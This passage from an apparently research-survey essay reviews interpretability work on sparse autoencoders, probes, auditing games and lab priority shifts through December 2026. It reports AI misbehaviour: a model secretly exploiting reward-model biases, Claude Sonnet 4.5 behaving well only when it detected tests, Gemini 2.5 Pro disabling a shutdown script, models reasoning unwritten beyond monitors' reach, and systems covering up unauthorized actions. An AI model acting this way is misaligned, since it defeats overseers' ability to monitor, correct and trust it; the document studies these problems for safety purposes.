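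The distinction fits the results fairly well. The question-mark latent is a small example of discovery, and Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for grammatical sentences that predicted the labels in a well-known dataset surprisingly well, which led them to discover that many of the labels were wrong. Because such flaws are in the data, researchers can find them with a dictionary for a small open model before training a probe on a larger one, even if the larger model has no dictionary.

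Other discoveries were about the models themselves. Researchers found latents that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and were also surprised to find latents for planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game that tested discovery under more realistic conditions. They used the model that secretly exploits reward-model biases, on which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested natural language autoencoders. Four teams who knew nothing about the model's training were asked to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the hidden behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed.

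Dictionaries also need to be compared with simpler methods when they are used for discovery. In the auditing game, searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to using a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find flaws in their datasets without a dictionary, by reading the pretraining passages to which an ordinary linear probe gave the highest scores. Dictionaries helped people find things they had not expected, but in these cases they were rarely the only way to do so. A list of successes also leaves out the searches that found nothing.

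### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues announced in the March report that their team was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They were troubled more by how hard it was to find a convincing task on which dictionaries beat the alternatives, after so much work by so many people, than by any single negative result. They thought the field had probably over-invested in the method, but they kept it as a tool and encouraged others to study its flaws. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

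In the same month, the team extended the argument to interpretability as a whole in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They gave up the goal of nearly complete reverse engineering because it still seemed far out of reach. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

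Nanda and colleagues saw their own work on dictionaries as the main cautionary example. They had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. They felt they had learned far more from tasks such as the test on harmful requests, where a prediction could turn out to be wrong.

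Other researchers took a success at Anthropic as their example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. When interpretability researchers subtracted a direction representing this detection from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Dictionary latents did no better than this simple direction.

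Sometimes the simplest method is to read a model's written reasoning instead of analyzing its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers found apparent confusion in its written reasoning about which instruction took priority. When they stated plainly in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

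Critics objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a measurable task. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical uses of a theory before inventing it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability requires resources that competing black-box methods do not. If only work that beats those methods survives, the field will favor winning comparisons over understanding.

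Nanda and colleagues partly agree. They say that some of the field should follow its curiosity, though their own team disagrees about how much, but they expect researchers to do too much of this because it is enjoyable. They also point out that a task can test understanding directly, as the auditing game does, and as does any prediction about a model that might turn out to be false. I think this answers the objection about understanding well, but it is less convincing on the objection about time, because the team tries to see within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and some ideas take years.

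### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the model had written it down. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that models will do this less often. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how the team's work had changed over the previous year.

The team used to aim mainly to explain models fully, by decomposing them into interpretable parts and showing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translations in its production systems, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

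The team continues to look for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also still does some basic research on how models reason and generalise from training, but at levels of description that don't require first listing all of a model's parts.

Many safety checks rely on a model's answer and the reasoning it writes beforehand. If the model can solve a problem without writing out the steps, those checks cannot examine them, although the activations must still contain whatever led to the answer. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

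Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know why a system acted this way, and the transcript may not show the reason.

A linear probe can detect a danger that researchers have already labelled, using very little compute. But nobody may have examples of the kind of plan that a model does not write down, so the case for text descriptions is much like the earlier case for dictionaries. The descriptions may also miss such a plan, as they missed the hints in Denamganaï's tests.

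### Those still aiming for a full account

Some researchers have kept the more ambitious goal. Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding mechanisms is far better than he had feared. He wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale people could not manage. His colleagues at Goodfire have begun to do this, and Tigges and colleagues published their neuron descriptions less than a month before Anthropic's update. Bushnaq, Sharkey and their collaborators are instead seeking a full account from the weights.

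The negative results in this section concern dictionaries trained on activations, so they do not refute the work on neurons or weight decomposition. But researchers have not yet shown that the parts identified by either approach do a practical job better than simpler tools. Neurons used as detectors usually performed worse than trained classifiers, and only very small models have been fully decomposed by their weights. A laboratory that needs working monitors within 18 months has good reason not to wait for either approach.

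The older line of work continues even at Anthropic, whose Fellows programme produced Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons, published ten days before the update.
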